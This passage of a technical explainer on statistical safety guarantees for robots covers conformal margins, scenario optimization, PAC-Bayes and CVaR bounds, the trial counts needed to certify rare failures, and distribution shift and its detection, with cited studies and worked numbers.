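where the brackets mean rounding up. With 18 errors or fewer and a 5% miss rate, k is larger than n, and no finite margin is valid.

The argument holds for any prediction model and any distribution of errors. A bad model leads to a wide margin, but the miss rate is still at most 5%. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are walks drawn without replacement from a fixed archive, although these are not independent. Errors at successive moments of a single walk are usually not exchangeable, because prediction errors tend to grow with time, so each walk contributes only one error.

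### From a margin to a safe path

The planner adds the margin to the required distance. If the robot must stay at least 1 metre from the pedestrian and the margin is 0.7 metres, the planner keeps the robot at least 1.7 metres from the predicted position at every moment. The robot is then at least 1 metre from the pedestrian whenever the prediction is off by no more than 0.7 metres. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual method when people do not react to the robot.

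The planner must still find a path. If the pavement is 3 metres wide and the pedestrian is likely to walk down the middle, no point beside the pedestrian is 1.7 metres away. The robot then has to wait or turn back, and the 95% guarantee does not cover what happens while it does.

The 95% in this example applies to a whole walk. If the engineers set a separate margin for each of 50 moments, they would have to divide the 5% among them, as in chance-constrained control. Divided equally, that allows a miss rate of 0.1% per moment, which requires at least 999 recorded walks. A single margin based on the largest error in each walk requires only 19, but it applies throughout the walk, including the first second, when predictions are most accurate. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise from earlier work, in which the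 error at each moment is multiplied by a weight before the largest is taken. The weights are determined from a separate set of recordings.

The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 walks that the engineers might have recorded, and they have only one set. About 44% of such sets give a margin that covers less than 95% of new walks, and about 5% give one that covers less than 91%. To be 95% confident that their margin covers at least 95% of new walks, the engineers must use the 98th smallest error. This rank comes from the same binomial calculation as a held-out test bound.

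Cherenson and Panagou (2026) use that exact calculation in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a simpler formula that reduces the permitted miss rate by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For n = 1,000 rollouts, a 10% miss rate and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the simpler formula selects the 939th smallest error, and the exact calculation selects roughly the 916th. The ordinary rank, whose guarantee holds only on average, is 901.

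### Choosing many numbers at once

A margin is a single number, but engineers often have to choose many at once, such as all the thrust settings in a manoeuvre. Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti developed scenario optimization for such problems in the 2000s. The engineers draw N independent cases, for example N recorded wind patterns, and find the cheapest design that satisfies the constraints in all of them. The theory then limits V, the probability that this design violates the constraints in a new case. If the problem is convex and has d design variables,

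Pr( V > ε ) ≤ Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

The right-hand side is the sum from the Clopper-Pearson bound with d − 1 failures. A design with ten variables that works in every sampled case therefore gets the same limit as a fixed policy that failed nine of N tests. For a confidence of 1 − δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ (2/ε)( d + ln(1/δ) )

With ten variables, a 5% violation rate and 99% confidence, this formula gives 585 cases, but the exact sum shows that about 370 are enough.

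In a convex problem, the point halfway between two permitted designs is also permitted. As a result, at most d of the sampled cases determine the best design, and removing any other case leaves it unchanged. A new case can violate the design only if it would be one of the d determining cases in the enlarged sample of N + 1. As in the earlier ranking argument, all N + 1 cases are equally likely to be among the determining cases, so the average probability of a violation is at most d/(N + 1). With five variables and 99 cases, that is 5%, the same as for the pedestrian margin. A conformal margin is in effect the solution to a scenario problem with one variable, in which the engineers discard the few largest errors.

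Avoiding an obstacle is not a convex problem, because a robot can pass on the left or on the right but not halfway between. Any number of sampled cases may then determine the best design, so the formula no longer applies. Engineers can choose a side first, which often makes the rest of the problem convex. With later versions of the theory, they can instead solve the nonconvex problem and then count the sampled cases that determined the design.

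Training a neural network is also not a convex problem. Even if it were, 10,000 weights and a 5% violation rate would require about 400,000 cases. The formula requires large samples when there are many variables or ε is very small. Higher confidence adds relatively few cases, contrary to the objection by Ma and colleagues that scenario methods often need large samples to reach it. In the example with ten variables, lowering δ from 1% to one in a million adds only 368 cases.

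### When a new margin changes the behaviour it describes

Pedestrians respond to robots. In a simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a pedestrian moves away from a car, moving faster the closer the car is, but the prediction model leaves this reaction out. If the car starts with a wide margin, it keeps its distance, the pedestrian hardly reacts, and the prediction errors are small. A margin based on these small errors is narrow, so the car passes closer and the pedestrian moves away more. The prediction errors are then larger than the ones used to set the margin.

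The margins in the simulation were meant to cover 90% of walks. Those based on a single early set of errors had a radius of about 0.54 and covered almost none. When the researchers recalculated the margin after every batch of 1,000 rollouts, coverage also fell to nearly zero in the first few batches. It recovered once the margin, and therefore the car's behaviour, stopped changing.

The same can happen without any people, because the error in a robot's model of its own motion often depends on the commands it receives. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which a conformal margin makes a safe system unsafe. A robot at position x must stay where x is at least zero, and it starts somewhere between 0 and 1. Its model assumes that its velocity equals the command u, but the true velocity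 is

−(1 + x)u

To measure the model's error, the engineers always send the command −0.3, which moves the robot away from the boundary, so every run is safe. In 90% of two-second runs, the error stays below 1.34. The engineers then add a control barrier function filter with this margin and a gain of 0.5. The filter sends commands of at least 1.34 − 0.5x, which the model predicts will push the robot away from the boundary. In reality they push it towards the boundary, and it crosses within 0.64 seconds from every starting point.

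The example is mathematically correct, and the margin does cause the failure, since the same filter with a margin of zero never sends a positive command and the robot stays safe. But the example is extreme, because the model has the direction of motion wrong and its error is always at least twice the size of the command. Near the boundary, a margin of r leads to a command of r, and so to an error of 2r. With these settings, no margin is large enough to cover the errors it causes in 90% of runs. The example proves that a calibrated margin can lose its guarantee, but it does not show how often this happens in practice.

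The simulations in the same paper suggest that the effect can be much milder. In one, a robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles. A margin calculated once covered the model errors in 66.8% of runs, and one recalculated after each batch covered them in 87.2%, against a target of 90%. The robot hit nothing with either margin. The filter allows for an error as large as the margin in the most harmful direction, so a larger error doesn't necessarily cause a collision. In a test with a pendulum, a margin calculated once worked well.

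### Remedies based on a sensitivity limit

One remedy is to limit how much the errors can change when the policy changes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume in their 2025 paper that changing the car's commands by one unit moves the pedestrian's path by at most β. If q is the margin that fits the current policy, a margin for the next policy has to satisfy

r_new ≥ q + β · (largest change in the commands)

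The commands in turn depend on the new margin. Suppose that they change by at most L for each unit of change in the margin, and let κ = βL. If κ is below 1, the smallest margin that is sure to satisfy the condition is

(q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r

(q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r

where r is the current margin. For example, if the car now uses 2 metres, the recorded errors call for 0.8 and κ is 0.3, the next margin is 1.08 metres. If the errors in the next batch again call for 0.8, the margin after that is 0.86. The car approaches the pedestrian gradually, and each step is small enough for the old errors to remain informative.

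In the simulation, the radius settled at about 0.78, and coverage stayed at or above 90% throughout. In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others, and the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds with κ set to 0.6. The safety proof holds for this value, but the proof that the margin settles holds only for κ below 1/3. No method in the comparison led to a collision, even without the correction, apparently because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

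The main difficulty is finding β. The simulated pedestrian follows a smooth formula, but a real one may decide to cross when a car slows down only slightly. The pedestrian's path then jumps from waiting to walking, and no finite β limits the change. The method also requires an initial margin already known to be safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any policy the car might use, but the planner then has to find a path that keeps that margin.

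The 2026 method for model errors doesn't need a safe starting margin, but without one the first batch of rollouts has no guarantee. The method still needs a sensitivity limit, and the one Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive grows exponentially with the length of the run. They suggest estimating the limit from data instead, which lowers the overall confidence. In the maze, with κ set to 0.3, the corrected margin covered the errors in 99.8% of runs. Each of the 20 rounds had 95% confidence, so, as with PB-SAC's certificates, the theorem gives no confidence that all 20 margins were valid together.

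A sensitivity limit is more realistic when engineers designed everything that reacts. Cherenson and Panagou simulated three light and three heavy drones carrying a load together. Each type of drone has its own margin for the difference between the commanded and actual forces. They used the controller's equations and limits on the force errors to calculate sensitivities of 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones. Drones in one mission affect each other, so each mission counts as a single data point for each type.

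After five rounds of 500 missions, the margin for the light drones had fallen from 1.5 newtons to 0.16, while the margin for the heavy drones had barely changed, at 1.48. The margins covered the errors in 99.9% and 96.1% of missions, against a target of 90%. If no new margins satisfy the inequalities, the drones return to a conservative margin that the engineers must already know is valid.

### A remedy based on a safe policy

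*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy whose risk is known to be acceptable and limits how much more often a new policy may choose any action. It does not rely on a limit on how the world reacts. Suppose the safe policy overtakes a cyclist 2% of the time and otherwise waits, while the new policy would overtake 40% of the time. A cap of 5 limits overtaking to five times 2%, or 10%. Waiting stays at 60%, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 raises overtaking to about 14%.

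The safe policy's records are enough to estimate the risk of this mixture. Each recorded overtaking gets a weight of about seven, because the mixture overtakes seven times as often, and each recorded wait gets a weight slightly less than one. The program tries increasingly large caps and keeps the last one before the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the unknown next case, exceeds the permitted level.

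The guarantee bounds the average loss over new situations and possible sets of records, with an extra term that grows if replacing one record could change the cap substantially. The exact weights take too much computation to find, so the program approximates them, and the theorem does not cover the approximation.

Robots pose two further problems. Many planners and filters always give the same command in the same state, so the safe policy's records contain no information about a different command from the new policy. The ratios also multiply over a trajectory. If the new policy's commands are 1.2 times as likely at each of 50 steps, the whole sequence is about 9,100 times as likely, and a single record can dominate the estimate. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on choosing training data and on designing sequences that mimic biological molecules, where each decision counts separately,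 but not on controlling a robot.

| Remedy | What the engineers must know | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, 2025 | How strongly people can react to a change in commands; a safe first margin | A chosen share of runs after each update, with a stated confidence |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, 2026 | How much a change of policy can increase the model's error | The same, from the second batch on |
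| Cherenson and Panagou | The sensitivity for each type of robot; a valid fallback margin | A chosen share of missions for each type, with a stated confidence |
| Prinster and colleagues | A safe policy; the probability of each action under both policies | The average loss, plus a term for instability |

### Conformal margins around a learned model

Engineers can avoid the circular dependence if the robot does not use the margin. Ma and colleagues first train a policy and a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. They then use 1,000 trajectories to calculate a margin for the prediction error at each step, with a miss rate of 10% per trajectory. These margins form a tube around a predicted trajectory, and a verifier checks whether any part of the tube reaches an unsafe state. The policy does not use the tube, so calculating it does not change the robot's behaviour.

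They repeat the check for N = 2,000 new starting states. If the tube is safe for a share x̂ of them, their theorem gives the following lower limit on the probability of a safe run:

( x̂ − √( ln(2/δ)/2N ) ) (1 − α)(1 − δ)

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is at most 82.9%, even if all 2,000 tubes are safe.

The theorem assumes 90% coverage from each starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states, so the predictions could fail every time from the hardest tenth of them. With only average coverage, if a share x of all starting states has safe tubes, the probability of a safe run is at least x − α on average over calibration sets, instead of x(1 − α). For α = 0.1, this lowers the bound only from 87.3% to 87% when x = 0.97, but from 45% to 40% when x = 0.5.

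The training also rewards policies whose tubes are narrow and safe. Ma and colleagues compared their policies with those of five other methods in seven simulated settings. For balancing a pole on a cart, none of the other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while the new policy's guarantee lasted at least 50. Two of the other methods matched the new one on some drone tasks, but only because their drones learned to barely move. Some methods earned more reward than the new one on other tasks but were much less safe.

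The engineers could also use the 1,000 calibration trajectories to test safety directly. If all of them were safe, they would support a safety rate of at least 99.7% at 95% confidence, well above the 82.9% that the tubes can certify. The tubes are more useful when the definition of an unsafe state changes. If someone declares a new no-fly zone, the engineers can check the existing tubes against it without flying the drone again, provided its policy does not react to the zone.

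### Control from camera images

A robot that sees only images has no list of positions and speeds to put a margin around. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and another to predict how a command changes it. A third network estimates the shape of a bound on the prediction error, and conformal prediction sets the bound's size. The planner, SLS², chooses commands and corrections for later deviations, and keeps the resulting tube of latent states within a region that a learned classifier labels safe. To keep the chance of exceeding the error bound during a run of T steps to at most δ, it allows a chance of δ/T at each step.

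The method does not need equations of motion or Dean and colleagues' limit on the slope of perception errors. Its theorem does assume that errors under the new planner are exchangeable with the calibration errors, which came from randomized runs. A new policy can break this assumption. Nath and colleagues support it by varying the starts and goals in the calibration runs and keeping the tube close to the calibration data, but neither measure ensures exchangeability.

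The theorem also covers only whether the latent states stay in the tube. Real-world safety also depends on the classifier, whose threshold is set so that it accepts only a small share of unsafe images from a held-out set. However, the planner minimizes its objective over the plans that the classifier accepts, so it may be more likely than chance to find one of the classifier's mistakes.

The next table gives the share of simulated runs that stayed safe. There were about 35 runs for each method and task.

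| Task | SLS² | Same planner without the tube | Learned reachability filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a two-jointed arm within joint limits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carrying a cube below a height limit | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Moving a rope with two arms around an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% |

The tube clearly helped on the two harder tasks. Even 35 safe runs out of 35 show only that the safety rate is at least about 88%, at 99% confidence, so the simulations do not confirm a very small failure probability. On real hardware, two robot arms stretched a rope to match a goal image, but the planner ran without the tube or the safety constraints.

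### Errors or whole rollouts?

For a bound on whole rollouts, the environment can include both the pedestrian's starting position and how that pedestrian would respond to any movement of the robot. A bolder policy then changes the pedestrian's path but not the distribution of pedestrians. The cost of each rollout already includes the reaction, so the bound needs no sensitivity limit. Conformal prediction has difficulty because its data are the paths, which depend on the policy.

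| | Conformal margin | Scenario optimization | Held-out test of whole rollouts | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Past prediction errors | Constraints in sampled cases | Outcomes of one fixed policy | Costs of many policies in the same environments |
| Condition on the data | Old and new errors exchangeable | Cases i.i.d. and unaffected by the design | Rollouts i.i.d. | Environments i.i.d. |
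| Further conditions | The planner finds a path that allows for the margin | Convex problem with few variables | Policy fixed before the test | Prior chosen before the data |
| After a change of policy | New errors or a sensitivity limit | Same cases, if the constraints can be recalculated | New test | Same environments, if the costs can be recalculated |

Scenario optimization and PAC-Bayes bounds can reuse the same cases for a new policy only if the team can work out what would have happened under that policy. A simulator can do this for wind and fixed obstacles. For people, it needs a model of how they react, and an error in that model affects the bound much as a wrong β affects a conformal margin. A held-out test with real pedestrians needs no such model, but the engineers must choose the policy first and run it around people before they have any guarantee.

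## When does a statistical guarantee say too little?

Bounds on whole rollouts need no sensitivity limit, but they cover only average performance over environments from one distribution. A robot can do well on average and still fail every time in a particular home, and the bound may not apply once the robot moves to another city. Showing that failures are very rare takes far more environments than most robotics teams collect.

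### One dish in twenty or one home in twenty

Suppose a manufacturer guarantees that a household robot drops at most 5% of the dishes it carries, averaged over homes. The guarantee holds if the robot drops one dish in twenty in every home. It also holds if the robot carries every dish safely in 95% of homes and drops every dish in the rest, perhaps because its camera doesn't detect their glass tables. In the second case, one owner in twenty has a robot that is useless for carrying dishes.

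Owners would prefer a limit for their own home. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) points out that exact guarantees for each individual case are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) explains that, with continuous data, a method that provided them would have to give a trivial answer, such as a margin wide enough to cover everything. These results concern prediction sets like the conformal margins, but a similar difficulty arises with robots. If no two homes are alike, the sample contains no data about the next owner's home. Engineers can use the sample to predict results in that home only by assuming that similar homes give similar results.

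### Separate limits for groups of homes

A team can still calculate a separate limit for each group of homes, such as those with glass tables. Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, apply a PAC-Bayes bound to each of n groups and divide δ by n, so that all the limits hold together. For a group A with m homes in the sample, this gives

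kl( R̂_A ‖ R_A ) ≤ [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2n√m/δ) ] / m

Suppose the robot drops 5% of dishes in a sample of 1,000 homes, the posterior equals the prior, and δ is 0.01. The ordinary bound limits the average drop rate to 8.4%. If the team divides the homes into 20 groups of 50, each with a 5% drop rate, the limit for each group rises to 30%, mostly because the samples are smaller. To lower each group's limit to 8.4%, the team would need about 1,360 homes per group, or about 27,000 in total.

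Rare groups require even larger random samples. If 1% of homes have glass tables, a random sample needs about 136,000 homes to include 1,360 of them. The team can avoid sampling that many by seeking out homes with glass tables, because the group's limit requires only that the homes within the group be i.i.d. The team must define the groups before it sees the results, because otherwise it could group together homes where the robot did well by chance.

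Atbir and colleagues combine the groups into a single number, the highest average cost under any reweighting that multiplies a group's usual share by at most 1/α. With α = 1, this is the ordinary average. With 20 equal groups and α = 0.05, all the weight can go to the worst group. Their bound on this number applies to a single policy drawn from the posterior, but it contains a factor of 1/α. In the example with 50 homes per group, this factor of 20 raises the limit from 30% to about 99%. The factor is unnecessary here because the separate limits already hold for every group at once, including the worst. The combined form is more useful when α is close to 1 and a few groups are tiny.

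Atbir and colleagues tested their bounds on classification data with rare classes, such as oil spills that make up 4% of the examples, but not on robots. The bound was always tightest at α = 1, where the rare class gets no extra weight, but that setting did not give the best classifier. Engineers therefore cannot choose α by finding the lowest bound, and have to decide how much the worst-served group matters.

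### The worst 5% of homes

If nobody knows which feature of a home causes trouble, the team can limit the average cost in the worst fraction α of homes, whatever those homes have in common. This average is called the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). At α = 0.05, the CVaR is 5% for a robot that drops one dish in twenty in every home, and 100% for a robot that drops every dish in one home in twenty.

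CVaR adds information to the average only when the cost is graded, such as the share of dishes dropped in each home. If each home counts only as a success or a failure and the failure rate is p, the CVaR is p/α, or 1 if p is larger than α, so it can be calculated from the average alone.

*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) proves a bound on the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. Its margin shrinks roughly as 1/√(αN), where N is the number of samples, instead of 1/√N. With α = 0.05, 10,000 homes give about the same margin as 500 homes would for an ordinary average. If the robot drops 5% of dishes in each of the 10,000 homes and the posterior equals the prior, the theorem limits the average drop rate in the worst 5% of homes to 21%, with 99% confidence. The ordinary bound on the average across all homes is 6.0% for the same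 data, which would allow the robot to drop every dish in one home in 17.

With only 1,000 homes, the theorem is almost useless. Even if the robot never drops a dish in the sample, the limit for the worst 5% of homes is 86%. The ordinary bound gives a better limit. The worst 5% of homes cannot account for more than the whole average, so the team can divide the ordinary limit of 0.87% by 0.05 to get about 17%.

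The team also needs to watch enough dishes in each home. If the robot drops 5% of dishes in every home and the team records only 20 dishes per home, the worst 5% of homes will show a drop rate of about 17% by chance. The limit will then be higher than necessary, but it will still hold.

### How many trials does a rare failure take?

For a policy that never fails in training, the PAC-Bayes bound has a simple formula. In this case kl(0‖q) equals −ln(1 − q), so

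R(P) ≤ 1 − exp( −[ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / N )

With N = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and no divergence from the prior, the sum in brackets is 8.75 and the limit is 0.87%. To certify a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, N must be large enough that

ln(2√N/0.01) / N ≤ 0.0001

which takes about 111,000 environments.

A held-out test needs fewer trials. If none of its n trials fails, the exact binomial upper limit p on the failure rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. For small p, n is almost exactly ln(1/δ)/p, or about 46,000 trials for p = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01.

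| Failure rate to certify | PAC-Bayes environments | Held-out trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 860 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 111,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.5 million | 4.6 million |

Both columns give best-case figures. The PAC-Bayes figures assume that the posterior equals the prior, meaning that training has changed nothing. If training picks one policy from a list of 50, the PAC-Bayes figure in the third row rises to 152,000. The held-out figures assume no failures, but a policy that fails once in 20,000 trials, half the allowed rate, has only a 10% chance of completing 46,000 trials without one. A test that allows one failure needs 66,000 trials, and a test that allows five needs 131,000.

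If each real trial takes a minute, 46,000 trials take 32 days of continuous testing, and each one needs a newly sampled environment. A simulator that runs each trial in 0.01 seconds finishes in eight minutes. But if the simulator leaves out something that causes a failure in one real environment in 5,000, the robot's true failure rate is at least twice the certified one.

A worst-case proof needs no such sample. FaSTrack's margin covers a gust that occurs once in a million flights as fully as an ordinary breeze, provided that both lie within the assumed wind limits and the model of the drone is correct. It does not cover gusts beyond those limits. To show from data alone that such gusts occur on fewer than 1 in 10,000 flights, engineers would again need about 46,000 independent measurements, but wind measurements are cheaper than flights and can be collected without crashing a drone. Engineers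 can also set some limits from physical knowledge, such as the greatest force a motor can produce, but they have no comparable way to limit what a camera might see in a stranger's kitchen.

### How far success falls when the surroundings change

All these sample sizes depend on the assumption that new environments come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. The policy itself can shift that distribution, and so can outside changes such as winter weather or a new camera mount.

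*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such changes on 14 general-purpose policies for simulated robot arms. These policies take camera images and a written instruction, and some also learn to predict what will happen next. Each of the 8,000 test cases consists of two rollouts with the same starting state and the same actions until the gripper approaches an object. Then something changes in one of them, such as the object moving, the camera shifting or an obstacle appearing.

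The change lowered every policy's success rate by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The best policy's rate fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. New lighting or a new visual theme usually did little harm, while moved objects and altered camera images caused the largest losses. Sensor noise reduced one policy's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also moved the camera before the robot started, using 1,000 cases for each of three policies. The table gives success rates.

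| Policy | Original camera | Camera moved before the start | Camera moved during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π₀.₅ | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

If the 1,000 cases with the original camera were i.i.d., they would guarantee X-VLA a success rate of about 65% at 99% confidence. That guarantee would still hold for the original camera while the robot failed almost every time with the new one. The same change hardly affected HiMem-WAM, so the harm from a shift depends on the policy as well as the surroundings.

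### A bound for every nearby distribution

Majumdar and colleagues extend the PAC-Bayes bound to any new distribution D′ whose KL divergence from the training distribution D is at most a budget B. They use the change-of-measure inequality again, this time for environments instead of policies. Let R be the failure rate under D and R′ the failure rate under D′. For costs of 0 or 1 and any positive λ, the inequality gives

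λR′ ≤ KL(D′‖D) + ln( 1 + (e^λ − 1)R )

The choice λ = 1 gives a formula that an optimizer can use during training. For the final guarantee, the λ that makes the inequality strictest turns it into

kl( R′ ‖ R ) ≤ B

The calculation then has two steps and requires no sample from D′. The ordinary bound gives the highest failure rate R consistent with the training results, and the new inequality gives the highest R′ consistent with that R.

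For a given budget, the same inequality limits how much the share of any kind of environment can change. With a budget of 0.0819, a kind of obstacle field that makes up 10% of the training distribution can make up at most 24% of the new one.

Majumdar and colleagues chose this value for an experiment with the simulated ground vehicle. All the cylinders in a field had the same radius, between 0.1 and 1.1 metres. Small radii were more common in the training fields, while all radii were equally likely in the new ones. The average radius was therefore 11 centimetres larger in the new fields, a difference equal to 41% of the robot's radius. They knew both distributions exactly, so they could calculate the divergence of 0.0819. The last column of the table gives the ordinary limit when they trained on the new distribution instead.

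| Training fields | Robust limit for the new distribution | Measured failure rate there | Ordinary limit after training there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.276 | 0.081 | 0.170 |
| 1,000 | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.138 |
| 5,000 | 0.197 | 0.082 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 0.185 | 0.080 | 0.096 |

With 5,000 fields, the robust bound guarantees a failure rate of at most 0.197, more than twice the measured rate. More data would lower this limit only a little. A policy trained without the robust adjustment failed in about 5.5% of fields from the training distribution. If the robust policy has a similar rate, even unlimited data would lower the limit only to about 0.168, the largest R′ that satisfies kl(R′‖0.055) ≤ 0.0819. The limit stays this high because the bound must also cover a distribution that differs from the training distribution as much as the budget allows, with difficult fields three times as common.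 A sample of 500 fields from the new distribution gave an equally good limit.

The budget affects rare failures most. The next table applies the same inequality to other failure rates.

| Failure rate under D | Highest rate under D′ with B = 0.0819 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 1% | 7.2% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.01% | 1.9% |

A team that ran 46,000 trials to certify a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can guarantee only about 1 in 52 after a shift of this size.

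### Who could know the budget for real homes?

In the experiment, a formula for the radius gave the budget, but nobody has a formula for either distribution of homes. A team also cannot estimate the divergence directly from two samples of homes. Every home in the second sample differs in some way from every home in the first, so the team would first have to decide which differences count.

KL divergence also grows with the number of things that change. If each of the 30 cylinders had an independent radius, the same change in the distribution of radii would produce a divergence of 30 × 0.0819, or 2.46. For a policy with a 5.5% failure rate, the limit on the failure rate under the new distribution would then be 93%. The divergence is infinite if the new distribution includes anything that had probability zero in the old one. Moving a camera from one fixed position to another has this effect,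 so no finite budget covers the camera change that HiMem-WAM handled with little loss.

The most practical objection is that a team needs access to new homes to estimate the budget. If it has that access, it can run the robot there and calculate a held-out bound directly.

The team can still use the inequality in reverse, to find the largest budget that an acceptable failure rate allows. If the ordinary bound is 0.070 and the team can accept a failure rate of 0.15, the largest budget that keeps the limit below 0.15 is 0.038. Under that budget, a kind of environment that makes up 10% of the sample could grow to about 19%. The team can discuss whether a change of that size is plausible, even if it cannot prove that larger changes won't happen.

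### Training on harder environments

Engineers can try to make the policy less sensitive to distribution shifts instead of assuming a limit on their size. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, Ren and Majumdar (2021) train the policy on artificial environments that a program deliberately makes difficult.

They replace KL divergence with *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance that environments must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose one set of objects has lengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, a second between 1 and 2 metres, and a third between 2 and 3 metres. The KL divergence between any two sets is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is 1 metre between the first and second sets and 2 metres between the first and third, which better reflects how different they are.

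For images or 3D objects, the difficulty is to define a sensible distance. Ren and Majumdar train one network to compress each environment into a short list of numbers z and another to rebuild the environment from that list. A third network predicts the policy's cost from z. They limit its steepness, so that environments with very different costs lie far apart. Starting from a real environment z₀, the program then changes z to increase

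predicted cost(z) − λ‖z − z₀‖

The second term keeps the new environment close to a real one. For a mug, the result might be a similar mug with a smaller opening. The researchers add the new environments to the training set, retrain the policy and repeat the process, 30 times in the simulated experiments.

Three policies from each training method were tested on a real arm with the same 40 household objects. Policies trained on adversarial objects failed in 4 of 120 attempts, compared with 12 for policies trained on objects assembled from random shapes and 19 for policies trained with no additional objects. In a pendulum task with an onboard camera, adversarial training improved performance on unfamiliar images but slightly reduced it on familiar ones.

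This does not certify performance in real homes. The paper's bound covers the predicted cost but not the predictor's errors. The program can also generate only variations it has learned from the training set, so if that set contains only mugs, it is unlikely to produce a bowl.

Randomly varying a simulator's textures can also miss other important differences between a simulated robot and a physical one. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, trained π₀.₅ in a simulator with 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds. On a real robot, it succeeded in only 10.9% of pick-and-place trials. A version that combined practice in simulation with real demonstrations reached 81.3%.

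### Noticing that the surroundings have changed

Engineers who cannot limit a shift in advance may be able to detect it during use. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses the PAC-Bayes bound as the detector. If the robot fails much more often than the bound allows, its new environments are probably harder than the training ones.

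Farid and colleagues use a slightly looser version of the bound that applies to a single policy drawn from the posterior instead of the average over such draws. Let C̄ be this upper limit on the policy's average training-distribution cost, and let Ĉ be its average cost in n new environments. The detector reports a harmful shift if

Ĉ − √( ln(1/δ′)/2n ) > C̄

The square-root term accounts for chance variation in the new trials. If the new environments are no harder than the old ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′.

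A robot arm was trained to pick up mugs, with a limit of 0.10 on its failure rate, and was then given bowls. A detector tested whether the failure rate now exceeded that limit. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, three failures in four attempts are enough for an alarm. The detector raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and after three on the real arm.

Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. An alarm after ten trials requires at least six failures, so a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 40% would usually go undetected at that point. The margin becomes small enough to detect a rise to 20% only after about 160 trials. The change in obstacle radius raised the measured failure rate to 0.082, against an ordinary limit of 0.070. By the same formula, detecting that change would take about 11,000 fields.

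The detector can also return an inconclusive result or an all-clear, which means that the new environments are no harder than the old ones. It can give an all-clear only if the new failure rate plus a similar margin is below a lower limit on the old failure rate. For the mug policy, whose old failure rate is at most 10%, that would take at least 160 trials without a failure, and a policy that fails less often would need more.

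The theorem from Farid and colleagues limits how often the detector raises an alarm when nothing has become worse. They describe this limit, 5%, as the greatest chance that an alarm is wrong, but that chance can be much higher. If one deployment in a hundred has a harmful shift, and the detector catches all of these but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the others, about five alarms in six are false. In their simulations, the false alarm rate was much lower than 5%.

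Because the new detector judges by how well the drone performs, harmless changes rarely trigger it. In a simulated test with four randomly placed obstacles, the drone performed about as well as in training. Two common detectors that use the network's outputs flagged 100% and 98.6% of these test sets as unfamiliar, while the new detector flagged 0.1%. The new detector can also pick up problems that don't appear in the drone's depth images, such as wind. When a fan blew air at about 5 metres per second across the Parrot Swing's course, ten flights were enough to trigger an alarm. Ten flights through narrower gaps did not trigger one.

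Every alarm comes after the robot has done badly. Dropping a few bowls may be an acceptable way to find out that a policy trained on mugs does not work on bowls, but a car would have to crash several times to provide the same evidence. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted performance instead of actual performance, so that a robot could recognize an unfamiliar environment before it fails. The predictor would then have to be accurate in environments where it had no training data.

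## Can statistical bounds and worst-case methods be combined?

An alarm based on a robot's results comes only after the robot has performed badly, whereas a safety filter can act before a collision. But the filter's safety proof depends on equations, limits and sometimes a learned network, any of which may be wrong. Several research groups therefore use a worst-case method to design the controller and a statistical bound to certify it.

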